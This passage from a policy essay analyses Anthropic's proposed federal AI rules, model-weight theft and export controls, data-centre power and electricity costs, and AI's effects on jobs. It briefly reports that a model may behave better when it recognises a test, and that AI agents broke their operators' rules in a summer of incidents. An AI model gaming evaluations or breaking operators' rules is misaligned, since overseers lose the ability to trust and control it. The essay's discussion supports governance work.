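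State laws rely on public disclosure. California's SB 53 normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold Anthropic proposes. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report. Anthropic also supported the New York law and a related Illinois law, SB 315.

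These laws probably changed little at Anthropic, which says that much of the compliance document it published under SB 53 evolved from practices it had followed for years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise found that, across the country, the strictest state bills failed and modest ones that copied industry practice became law. The laws still matter because companies now risk fines for breaking commitments they could otherwise have quietly dropped.

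OpenAI published its own federal proposal on 2 June.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's proposal | Executive Order 14409 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, automated research | Similar, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking | Catastrophic risks in general |
| Who tests | The developer and an outside evaluator | The developer and CAISI | Government agencies | The developer |
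| When outsiders test | At regular intervals | Before release | Before trusted partners get access | No outside test required |
| Can the government block a model under it? | Yes, for the four risks | No | No | No |

Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would test every leading model before release but could not stop one. Anthropic's proposal would let the government stop a model but would not guarantee a test before release. A law that combined required testing with the power to stop a model would come much closer to the aviation system that Amodei describes.

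### Can anyone measure these risks?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's proposal and leaves Anthropic's for later. Several of Khan's objections apply to both proposals.

The most serious problem is that nobody has an agreed way to measure two of the four risks on Anthropic's list, loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself. An evaluator can check whether a hacking attempt worked, but measuring loss of control means judging how a model behaves when it has no sign of being watched, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it. An agency that sued over a finding about loss of control could struggle to persuade a judge. Enforcement will therefore probably be uneven across the four risks, and is likely to focus at first on hacking, where the evidence is clearest.

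Khan also warns against cancelling state laws before a federal system works. Anthropic is more careful about this than OpenAI, because it would let Congress override state laws only with a law at least as strict as Anthropic's own framework. But Anthropic would give companies up to six months after enactment to engage an evaluator, and good evaluators may take longer than that to become established. If state laws lapsed on the day Congress acted, there would still be a gap before evaluations began.

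She is sceptical that private evaluators are needed at all, because with roughly five leading developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts private evaluators eventually but insists that the government must always be able to act when they fail. One of Anthropic's proposed protections would prevent this by confining the agency to the listed violations. If its officials saw a risk that the evaluator had missed, they could not act on their own assessment of the danger.

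I would give the agency a narrow emergency power, subject to quick court review. Anthropic's framework already allows temporary measures when catastrophe is imminent, so this would be a small change. But the Fable 5 episode shows why a company in Anthropic's position might hesitate to propose it.

Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, worries about smaller companies, noting that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of regulation. He recommends expiry dates so that legislators must check whether the laws work. Expiry dates suit a technology that changes this fast, though companies might delay costly changes if they expect a law to lapse.

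Even perfect tests of American models would leave the public exposed to models from elsewhere, so half of Anthropic's framework covers defences that work whatever the source of an attack. Under it, companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government would stockpile replacement equipment for power grids and waterworks, and pay for a system that can handle 10 to 100 times as many reported software flaws as today's.

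### Why stolen weights would undo export controls

Export controls deny China the computing power used to train AI models, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of that training without the chips. Anthropic told the White House that the theft of a single frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of controls.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying it would take about three months, giving security staff far more time to notice.

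Running a stolen model for hundreds of millions of customers would take an enormous number of chips, but a military hacking unit could do a lot of damage with far fewer. The unit would also have the model without its developer's filters. Stolen weights are therefore most dangerous when the model has skills like those of Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic asked for

In 2025 Anthropic mostly wanted help from the government. It proposed that AI companies and intelligence agencies exchange warnings through classified and unclassified channels, as banks and power companies already do through sector-wide information centres. It also wanted more employees to get security clearances quickly, because an intelligence officer who knows that a foreign service has approached a particular engineer can't tell the company if nobody there is cleared to hear it.

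Besides security standards for AI data centres, NIST would write standards for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and an intruder who controls the machine can then copy it. With confidential computing, the chip receives the key only after it proves with a digital signature that it is genuine and running approved software. It then decrypts the model's weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. This would make theft from a rented data centre much harder, but it wouldn't stop someone who is authorised to change the approved software.

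By June 2026 Anthropic also wanted governments to require large developers to maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders, hire people to attack their own systems, and report what kinds of weakness they found. Evaluators with access to unprotected models would need strong security too, which is sensible because each new evaluator is another place to steal from.

The AI Action Plan adopted part of the 2025 list. Agencies rarely discuss clearances and intelligence sharing, so outsiders can hardly judge what has happened on either since. The clearest public result came on 16 October 2026, when CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of them: give AI agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections to an approved list, and watch closely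 for ways to copy model weights.

After a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke their operators' rules, the agencies wrote these practices to address that problem. Many of the measures would also hinder a foreign spy. But the practices fall short of the standards Anthropic requested, and they are voluntary.

### How good are the labs' defences?

The best-documented espionage case involved an insider. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, even though Google has one of the strongest security teams in the industry.

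OpenAI had a smaller breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into an internal discussion forum and took details of its technology. The *New York Times* reported it more than a year later. OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board but not the public, because they believed the hacker was a private individual.

Neither case involved model weights, and both came before the 2025 requests. But they show that an AI company can lose valuable secrets without a sophisticated attack, and that the public may not hear about a theft for a long time. Because of that delay, the small number of known cases is weak evidence of good security.

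The outside ratings mentioned earlier also put AI companies two or three levels short of the security needed to keep out a determined major state. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, but the new standard excluded attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company. Anthropic's argument about China is mainly concerned with those attackers.

Anthropic has suggested that government agencies eventually help test companies' defences by attacking them. These tests would be the most informative check available, because the NSA knows better than any private firm how state hackers work. Taking part voluntarily would also be a small burden for Anthropic compared with the rules it wants Congress to impose on its competitors.

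## How much power does Anthropic want built for AI, and who should pay?

In 2025, Anthropic worried that American companies would have enough chips for powerful AI but not enough electricity to run them. In March of that year, it told the White House that by 2027, training one frontier model would take networked groups of computers drawing about 5 gigawatts (GW). It suggested a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by the same year.

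A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to power roughly 750,000 American homes. Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the country's largest nuclear power plant, can produce about 4.5 GW, according to the EIA, the federal agency for energy statistics. One training run would use more than the whole plant can produce, and the national target would take about 11 plants of that size. The projections in GreenTech Lead's *US Renewable Energy Hits 26% of Electricity in 2025* add up to about 1,300 GW of capacity for all American power plants at the end of 2026. The 50 GW target is about 4 percent of that.

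The 5 GW figure fits Amodei's forecast that powerful AI would take millions of chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, 5 GW could run about 3.3 million.

### How Anthropic arrived at 50 gigawatts

*Build AI in America*, published in July 2025, explained Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic expected a handful of American companies to need about 5 GW each for their largest training runs, or 20 to 25 GW in total. Running the finished models for customers would take at least as much again. By then Anthropic had also moved the dates in its estimate later.

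| Date | Power for one training run | Power for AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5 GW by 2027 | 50 GW of additional capacity by 2027 |
| July 2025 | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | At least 50 GW in total by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "Gigawatts" soon | At least 50 GW "over the next several years" |

In 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric expected AI data centres to need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028, while RAND later estimated 117 GW. Anthropic noted that the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use and argued that the country had to keep pace with global growth, which gives about 50 GW.

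That calculation shows what the United States would need to keep its current share. It would need less to stay ahead of China, whose AI companies are short of chips. If new data centres went to Canada or Norway instead, the American share would fall without China gaining anything.

### From federal land to the Defense Production Act

In March, Anthropic asked the government to speed up permits and approvals for transmission lines and help states and local authorities reduce their permit requirements. It also asked the government to consider spending existing federal funds on energy projects and to explore putting power plants and data centres on federal land. The July plan explains how this could work, mostly under existing laws.

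The Defense or Energy Department would lease a site in the western United States to an AI company. State and local zoning rules generally don't apply on federal land, and Anthropic considers zoning one of the most common reasons energy projects fail. The project would still need a federal environmental review, which can take years, but the government could start the review by studying the typical effects of a data centre before it chooses a site. Solar farms or geothermal plants on public land nearby would supply much of the power.

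The data centre would then need a transmission line. States normally have to approve these, and new lines have taken more than ten years on average. Anthropic suggested that the Energy Department become a partner in the line. States can't regulate a federal agency without its consent, so the department could approve the route itself. Two federal credit lines, of $3.25 billion and $2.5 billion, could help pay for construction.

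Finally, the new power plants would have to connect to the grid. Utilities took four to six years to approve a connection, and Anthropic wanted them to do it in two to three. Utilities could connect companies sooner if the companies agreed to use less power on days of peak demand, or they could auction places in the queue. As a last resort, the president could require a connection under the Defense Production Act, which lets him put orders for national defence ahead of others.

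Anthropic also wanted the government to guarantee purchases of transformers, circuit breakers and turbines when prices fell below a set level, and to guarantee loans to manufacturers. It said manufacturers hesitate to expand because AI's demand for power might weaken. With these guarantees, taxpayers would bear part of the cost if Anthropic's forecast turned out to be too high.

The plan is in tension with Anthropic's defence of state AI laws. In the same summer that Anthropic opposed a federal ban on those laws, it proposed ways to bypass state and local decisions about land and power lines. Treating the two differently is arguably justified, because one state can hold up a power line that several states need. Still, residents near a proposed data centre could fairly object that Anthropic supports local control over AI models, including its own, but not over its buildings.

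### One gigawatt, not five

The largest AI data centre in operation was built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, or just over 1 GW. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure could be from about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The seven largest American sites in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, have about 4.7 GW between them, less than Anthropic had expected a single training run to need by 2027.

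Anthropic's revised forecast looks more likely to be right for 2027 than for 2028. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, should reach about 2 GW in 2027 including cooling, although several companies share it. The largest site that Epoch AI expects in 2028 is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at about 2.7 GW with cooling. A 5 GW run that year would have to use several linked sites, which Anthropic's March 2025 wording allowed.

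OpenAI says it has already reached 10 GW of American computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But it signed contracts for 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days, so much of the total probably isn't running yet.

Power plants have been built faster than the data centre figures suggest. Developers added 53 GW to the US grid in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). These additions serve all kinds of customers, and their capacity overstates how much power they can supply to a data centre that runs day and night. Batteries, which store power but don't generate it, make up 24 GW of the 2026 plans. If solar farms average a quarter of their capacity over a year and wind farms a third, the other 62 GW would produce about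 21 GW on average, even with the new gas plants running constantly.

The queue for grid connections is the clearest sign that 2027 was unrealistic. At the end of 2025, proposed power plants and batteries with a capacity of 2,061 GW were waiting to connect, more than the country's existing capacity. The American Public Power Association, summarising research by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that the typical project waits well over three years for an agreement and more than five to start operating. At that pace, a project that applied on the day Anthropic wrote to the White House would open in 2030. Most projects never open, and only 13 percent of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

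The queue had shrunk to 1,919 GW by June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). This was partly because developers withdrew many projects, but several grid operators also signed a record volume of agreements in 2025.

The United States has so far kept its lead despite all this. Models improved sharply in 2026 on far smaller sites than Anthropic had forecast, and the best Chinese models were still months behind. Anthropic can reply that it expected power shortages to seriously limit American AI only from about 2028, so its main prediction remains untested.

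### What Washington did

Two days after Anthropic published its plan, Trump signed an executive order on data centre permits alongside the AI Action Plan. The order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts. It told agencies to look for ways to shorten environmental reviews, offer federal land, and consider a nationwide wetlands permit for data centres. Anthropic had proposed all of these too, but two days is too short for its plan to have shaped the order. The Energy Department then named four of its sites for data centres, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

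In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting very large electricity users. The commission had reformed the queue for connecting power plants in 2023, before Anthropic made any of its requests, so Anthropic deserves little credit for the recent improvement.

These measures mainly speed up approvals. They do less about the shortages of electricians and equipment that Anthropic also identified. American manufacturers take about three years to deliver some grid components.

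### Cheap energy and Gulf money

Anthropic connected electricity to the democratic lead by warning that American developers might move abroad. In March 2025 it told the White House that some authoritarian governments were already courting AI companies with "abundant, low-cost energy", and cited articles about data centres in the Middle East. A company that trained models or stored their weights in such a country would risk theft, and the host government could threaten to cut it off. In July, Anthropic's *Investing in energy to secure America's AI future*, which announced Amodei's appearance at an energy summit in Pennsylvania, claimed that whichever country controls the energy for frontier AI will shape the future of democratic values.

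The feared move abroad has not happened among the largest sites, since the five largest that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all in the United States. But Anthropic was about to accept a different kind of dependence on the Gulf.

Later in July 2025, Wired reported on a leaked memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. His main reason was that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

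Amodei said he would have preferred AI companies to refuse such deals together. Because other companies were willing to put even their 5 GW training runs in the Gulf, he thought Anthropic was at a disadvantage and had to offset part of it in a less objectionable way. He still opposed building the largest data centres there. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

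Money and data centres carry different risks, because a government that hosts a data centre could seize the machines or copy the weights, while a minority shareholder has no such access. But Amodei recognised in the memo that investors can gain influence simply because a company hopes they will invest again. His reasoning also resembles the race logic that Anthropic criticises elsewhere.

### Who pays when prices rise?

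American electricity prices rose 7.1 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, an analysis from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center. Data centres raise bills partly because they often need new lines and substations, and utilities tend to spread the cost over all their customers. Households and businesses in seven eastern and midwestern states are paying $4.4 billion for upgrades made for data centres between 2022 and 2024. Data centres also raise bills by competing with everyone else for electricity, which pushes up the market price.

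The second effect can cost existing customers more than the data centre pays for its own power. Suppose customers in a region use 100 GW at $50 per megawatt-hour, and a new 1 GW data centre raises the price by 2 percent, to $51. The data centre pays $51,000 an hour for its power, while the existing customers together pay an extra $100,000 an hour.

Other causes, such as fuel costs and ageing grids, raise prices too, so it is hard to establish how much of the increase is due to data centres. Willison's *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers* cites Bloomberg's finding that wholesale power in some areas near data centres cost up to 267 percent more in 2025 than five years earlier. That is the extreme case, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand.

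Anthropic promised in February 2026 to cover the increases that its data centres cause. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reported that the White House was discussing a similar commitment with large technology companies. In Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company made four main promises:

- It will pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly charges.
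- It will try to bring enough new power generation online to match what its data centres use.
- Until that power is available, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and pay for the effect.
- It will install systems that reduce its use of power at times of peak demand.

The promise on grid upgrades is fairly easy to check, because utilities know what the work costs and state regulators examine their charges. The promise on market prices is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data centre, so the payment depends on a model. In the example above, Anthropic's bill would halve if an expert estimated the increase at 50 cents instead of a dollar. Anthropic named no auditor and set no schedule for publishing the estimates.

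The pledge applies directly to data centres that partners develop for Anthropic, which should include New Carlisle. Anthropic promised only to explore further steps for capacity it leases in existing data centres. Colossus 2, which Anthropic uses alongside others, may therefore fall outside the firm commitments. A state regulator could close both gaps by choosing the expert itself and making payment a condition of connecting to the grid.

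### Data centres on the ballot

In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The share who told the Pew Research Center that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in the summer. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, issued an executive order on very large data centres, and in December the state was still deciding whether the order applied to a 500-megawatt project near the land of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*.

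Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined AI and data centres, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking of their electricity bills and how many of lost jobs or dangerous models. Many winning candidates had promised to act on data centres. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and governors have a lot of influence over data centres because states regulate utilities and most of the land that developers want.

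Despite the opposition, Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* found many huge sites still going ahead that month. That opposition still makes Anthropic's price pledge more important to its plans, since a company that wants faster permits needs the consent of people who expect to pay for the result. Building on federal land would avoid a local zoning vote, but the new plants and lines would still connect to the grid those voters use.

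## What does Anthropic predict for jobs, and what does it ask governments to do?

Amodei sees public hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider anxiety about what AI will do to people's livelihoods. His own warnings have added to that anxiety. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push American unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He thought it very possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10 percent a year while 20 percent of people had no job.

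The forecast therefore runs to May 2030. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so no outcome would strictly refute it. He later complained that some people thought he was describing job losses that had already happened.

### Why workers might not recover this time

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that earlier technologies did not cause lasting unemployment, and he uses farming as his example. Machines at first took over parts of the work, and farmers produced and earned more by concentrating on the rest. When machines could do nearly all the farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices.

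The middle stage can protect jobs for a long time, but only if demand grows enough. If software does 90 percent of a task, a worker who spends all day on the other 10 percent can produce ten times as much. A law firm with ten staff who can each draft ten times as many contracts needs all of them if clients want ten times as many, but only four if clients want four times as many. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something as it becomes cheaper.

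Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" the usual recovery in jobs, partly because AI is changing work faster than people can retrain. He admits that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, since workers could eventually catch up.

Amodei argues that the damage could last because AI could affect so many kinds of work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one can normally try another, but AI could affect all of them at once. It could also do the new jobs that would otherwise replace the old ones, because it substitutes for general cognitive ability rather than a particular skill. Amodei adds that AI tends to overtake weaker performers first in every field, and that retraining may not help people who struggle because of lower general ability. He fears that they could become an unemployed or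 very badly paid "underclass".

New machines also usually leave gaps for people to fill. Amodei expects AI companies to close these gaps quickly by collecting tasks their models fail at and training the next model on them. That has worked well in coding, but it is harder where success takes years to judge.

### Why jobs belong to the contest with China

In the *2028* paper, Anthropic lists resilience as one of four fronts and calls the ability to sustain "stability, cohesion, and good policymaking" a critical advantage. Amodei's essays suggest why, since he worries that job losses could force governments to deal with AI's other dangers amid public anger and perhaps unrest. A government facing mass unemployment might also struggle to keep up an unpopular chip policy for years.

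He also told Axios that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work. If AI removes that leverage, voters could lose influence to whoever owns the AI, so democracies would have reason to care about jobs even if they had no rival. Anthropic offers no evidence on whether China would cope better or worse with the same shock.

### From statistics to a framework

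In March 2025, Anthropic asked the White House mainly for better statistics on AI and work. Two months later, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn from their models. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offered several policy ideas for further study, explaining that neither the company nor outside experts knew how AI would change the economy.

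The *Economic Policy Framework* of June 2026, which Brookings says was the first from a leading AI developer, is much more specific. Anthropic (2026) starts with measures it recommends in any scenario. Governments would collect more data, require AI companies (including Anthropic) to report on workforce effects, and set up a small unit to watch for trouble. States would replace the old computer systems that struggled to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The other measures depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

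| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent, with workers losing and changing jobs quickly | Investment accounts for all; wage insurance; tax credits for companies that keep and redeploy staff; training grants; simpler occupational licensing |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment insurance that starts automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments after benefits run out |
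| 3 | Above historical peaks | Longer income support, moving towards the same amount for everyone; new taxes; possibly a basic income, public wealth funds or shares in AI companies for workers |

The investment accounts would expand an existing federal scheme for newborns so that it also covers young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually every working-age adult. Anthropic wants the accounts to be able to hold stakes in AI companies, which would give the public a share of the profits and could create more buyers for Anthropic's stock. Anthropic admits the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job by 2030. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $15,000 in 40.

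Anthropic fairly reports that the evidence for the other Tier 1 measures is mixed. Traditional government retraining has had inconsistent results, while short courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Tax credits for keeping staff can preserve jobs in a crisis, but they can also prop up inefficient companies, and some of the money would go to companies that had no plans to lay anyone off.

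The triggers are a weakness. An unemployment rate of 10 percent could come from an ordinary recession, and the rate can fall because people give up looking for work. Anthropic tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income as well, but sets no thresholds for them. It doesn't say which historical peak starts Tier 3. American unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933. If Anthropic means 1933, the 20 percent in Amodei's warning would not trigger it.

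One Tier 2 proposal bears directly on the lead over China. If job losses exceed the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that slow the pace at which companies replace workers. It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market. A country that slowed down alone could also fall behind. Domestic adoption is another of Anthropic's four fronts, and measures that protect stability by slowing it could let Chinese companies adopt AI faster than American ones.

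### How wage insurance would work

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and accepts a lower-paid one. Anthropic wants the payments to be temporary and capped, but gives no amounts. For example, a government could cover half the lost pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000.

1. A paralegal who earned $60,000 loses her job and takes one at $42,000, a loss of $18,000 a year.
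2. The government pays her half of that, $9,000, in the first year.
3. In the second year she receives $1,000 and reaches the limit.

If she would otherwise have stayed on an unemployment benefit of $500 a week, the government saves $500 for each week she starts work earlier. At a tax rate of 15 percent, it also collects about $120 a week from her new wage. The scheme then pays for itself if it gets her into work about 16 weeks sooner. If she would have taken the job immediately anyway, the government has spent $10,000 without changing her decision. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance covers its own cost, and less encouraging studies from Canada and Germany.

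In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei describes a more generous version in which the worker receives the whole difference. The paralegal would then have $60,000 whether she took a job at $50,000 or one at $42,000, so she would gain nothing by choosing the higher-paid job, and taxpayers would pay $8,000 more if she chose the other.

Both versions of wage insurance depend on workers being able to find other jobs. They suit a future in which AI affects some occupations and not others, but that isn't the outcome Amodei fears most. Anthropic acknowledges that measures linking income to employment could do harm if demand for labour falls permanently, yet Tier 3 still includes wage insurance with higher limits.

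### Who would pay?

In Tier 3, the government would need much more money just as its usual sources of revenue weakened. The United States taxes wages more heavily than profits and investment income. For example, if it taxed wages at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and wages made up $60 of every $100 the economy produced, it would collect $24. If the economy then grew by half but wages fell to 30 percent of it, the government would collect about $29 out of $150. That is more money but a smaller share of the economy, and many more people would need support.

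Anthropic lists possible remedies, including higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this tier. Amodei's 3 percent token tax would not raise nearly enough to fund a basic income. In January 2026, he imagined AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year. Even if the tax applied to all of that, it would raise $90 billion. Paying some 270 million American adults a basic income of $10,000 a year would cost $2.7 trillion, 30 times as much.

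Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". It has promised $350 million, with $200 million going to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers. Gizmodo noted that the federal government's response was unclear when the framework came out.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026, at companies that used the payroll provider ADP throughout. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

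Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment held steady or grew where they use it as an aid.

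Employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses and do not claim that AI caused the gap among young workers.

Other causes are possible. Google economists blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026), but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Remote work could also matter, because many jobs that people can do from home are desk jobs that AI affects, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. The gap remained after the Stanford team accounted for remote work, partly with data from the researchers Lambert and Schindler. Remote work also doesn't explain why young people lost ground mainly where AI replaces tasks.

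Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at what universities teach. Some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT's release, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

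Anthropic's own evidence comes from its Economic Index, which uses records of Claude conversations to track which tasks people bring to the model and whether they delegate those tasks or work on them with Claude. By October 2025, users had become more likely to delegate whole tasks. But the Index covers only one company's customers, and it doesn't track what happens to workers. If a manager asks Claude for a summary that an assistant used to write, the data includes the task but not what happens to the assistant's job.

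In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, drew on 18 months of this research and found that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. He expected no noticeable rise from AI over the next year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). Workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate had done no worse than others.

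McCrory's finding is compatible with the Stanford one. Official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted under any occupation. If companies hire fewer beginners, unemployment by occupation may barely change. McCrory also noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

The overall unemployment rate is moving in the opposite direction from Amodei's forecast. It fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The drop offers limited reassurance because it reflected a smaller workforce, and employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The same report describes young Americans as virtually locked out of the labour market.

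So far, building AI has also created jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026) puts spending on data centre construction at a record annual pace of $105 billion. Construction firms had added 95,000 jobs in 2026 by October and factories 101,000, partly because of the data centre boom, though many of those jobs will end when the construction is finished.

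### What the forecast would require by 2030

ABC Color's *EE.UU. destruyó 6.000 empleos en noviembre y el paro cae una décima* (2026) gives 6.9 million unemployed in the United States in November 2026. At an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, that means a workforce of about 172 million. In a workforce that size, 10 percent unemployment would be about 17 million people and 20 percent about 34 million. To reach those levels by May 2030, the number of unemployed would have to rise for three and a half years by roughly 250,000 a month for 10 percent, or 660,000 a month for 20 percent.

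The lower figure is not absurd, since unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in less than two years after December 2007, faster than the lower figure would require. But the national figures show no sign that such a rise has begun, and unemployment was close to 4 percent in May 2026, the early end of Amodei's range.

The forecast for entry-level jobs is closer to the evidence. The Stanford gap grew from 15 to 19 percent in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. It would have to widen almost twice as fast to reach 50 percent by then. The comparison is rough, since the gap compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with that of other young people, while Amodei spoke of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

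Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs also wouldn't necessarily raise unemployment as much as he describes. Reaching 10 percent would take about 10 million more unemployed people. For these job losses alone to account for them, there would have to be over 20 million such jobs, and nobody who lost one could have found other work. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, experienced staff or manual workers would almost certainly have to lose jobs too.

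### The economists' objections

Critics accuse Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. He agrees that the amount isn't fixed, but worries that AI will do the new work too. The dispute is therefore over whether AI will have lasting gaps in its abilities. McCrory thinks those abilities are "stubbornly jagged". He found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalogue whose tasks Claude handles entirely, and complex work still needs people to direct the model and catch its mistakes.

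Other economists expect companies to adopt AI slowly. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two, but he allows for slow adoption by spreading the job losses over as many as five years. He thinks start-ups will either help slow companies adopt AI or drive them out of business. He answers the suggestion that people will move to physical work by saying that powerful AI will soon improve robots. He is less certain about jobs that benefit from a human touch, but doubts that there are enough of them to employ nearly everyone.

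According to the theory of comparative advantage, people could still have work even if AI were better than them at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still hires him, because her hours are worth more in court. Similarly, if chips are scarce, companies will use them where they earn the most and leave other work to people. Amodei answers that when AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with people may outweigh the gain from employing them, and that even if it doesn't, wages could be very low. If the computing power to do an hour of office work costs 50 cents, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. Comparative advantage therefore protects human jobs only while computing power is scarce, and the data centres Anthropic wants built would make it less scarce.

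Amodei predicts rapid growth alongside mass unemployment, but companies can't sell record output to people without incomes. In September 2026, Anthropic published a model with three scenarios for the economy to the end of the decade, but the model calculates only what the economy could produce. Fortune (2026) points out that it leaves out whether anyone could afford to buy the output. Anthropic calls the model a "stark simplification". Government transfers could give people the money to buy that output, which makes the Tier 3 measures necessary for growth as well as fairness.

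### Are the warnings marketing?

A warning that AI can replace half of a company's junior staff is also an advertisement to that company. Amodei gave his warning to Axios after a day on stage promoting Claude's abilities. He recognised the contradiction, and said that critics who accuse AI companies of "hyping it up" should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" The question is fair, but it applies equally to any alarming claim. He has also pointed out that the token tax is against his own financial interest.

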